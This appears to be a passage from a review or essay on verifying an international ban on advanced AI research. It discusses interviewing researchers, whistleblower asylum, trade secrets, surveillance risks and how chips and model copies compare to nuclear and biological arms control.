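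The number of interviews is manageable, but getting honest answers is harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, with a critical core probably in the hundreds. Twenty teams, each holding two interviews a day for 250 days a year, could interview all 5,000 twice a year.

The draft treaty lets a researcher's home state oversee the interviews "to ensure no misconduct". This would protect researchers from bullying by foreign officials, but it would also put an official from their own government in the room. In Baghdad, the presence of a government official made denials almost worthless as evidence. It would be better to record the interview and let an independent lawyer attend, although a frightened researcher might still worry about who would hear the recording.

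Other parts of the draft deal with fear more directly. Countries would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and protection against retaliation would extend to close associates. This improves on the plans for Iraq, under which a scientist probably could not have brought parents or cousins. Contracts that forbid staff to report violations would be void, and punishing a whistleblower would itself break the treaty. But whistleblowers would still have to get out of the country before they could claim asylum.

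Companies would worry about trade secrets, since an interviewer who understood the work well enough to spot a lie could also learn how they train their models. Baker and colleagues would restrict interviewers to narrow questions agreed in advance. An honest "no" to "Did you work on any large training run that is missing from this list?" reveals little. But staff can rehearse answers to such narrow questions, so inspectors would need computer logs or purchase records to check the answers against. Secrets would be much harder to protect if Chinese auditors worked inside American AI companies and American auditors inside Chinese ones.

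The most serious objection is that governments could misuse a system for tracking researchers. *Article IX*, on the book's website, would monitor their "whereabouts" as well as their jobs. A government could use that information against dissidents, and a hostile one could use it to choose whom to kill, a realistic fear given the killings of Iranian nuclear scientists. Scher and colleagues admit that their system could assist authoritarian rule, but argue that uncontrolled superintelligence would be worse because it might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. Even if they are right, there is reason to want the least intrusive system that would work.

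The proposed safeguards include narrow authority for the monitors, a transparent system and control shared among several countries. Baker and colleagues would leave smaller projects alone, and they decline to recommend better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. These limits would help, but a ban on research cannot leave small projects alone if a few people could make the forbidden discovery.

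Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow as a precedent for monitoring scientists' employment. The precedent is weak because American auditors had no right to track what the scientists did outside their funded projects.

### People, hardware and finished models

AI today is closest to the biological case in how outsiders can learn from the people involved. Inspectors have no right to question anyone, so outsiders depend on people who choose to speak. They are more likely to hear from someone in a democracy than they were from the Soviet Biopreparat program, but that advantage will shrink if AI projects need fewer people or governments take them over.

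AI hardware most resembles fissile material as it was before anyone had agreed to count it. A few companies control the main steps in making the chips, and a frontier training run needs thousands of them. But the chips have uses as ordinary as those of industrial chemicals, so inspectors would need to check what the chips are being used for as well as how many there are. An agreement limited to the largest runs could probably rely on chip counts for some years. An agreement that applied from 130 chips upward would also depend on stopping research, and therefore on checking the people who are hardest for inspectors to check.

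Finished models are more like germs, because someone with one copy can make any number. An inventory of declared copies would not reveal a stolen one. But running a large model for many users takes a lot of chips, whereas germs can multiply in a cheap broth. Controls on hardware could therefore limit how widely someone used a stolen model, though they could not get it back.
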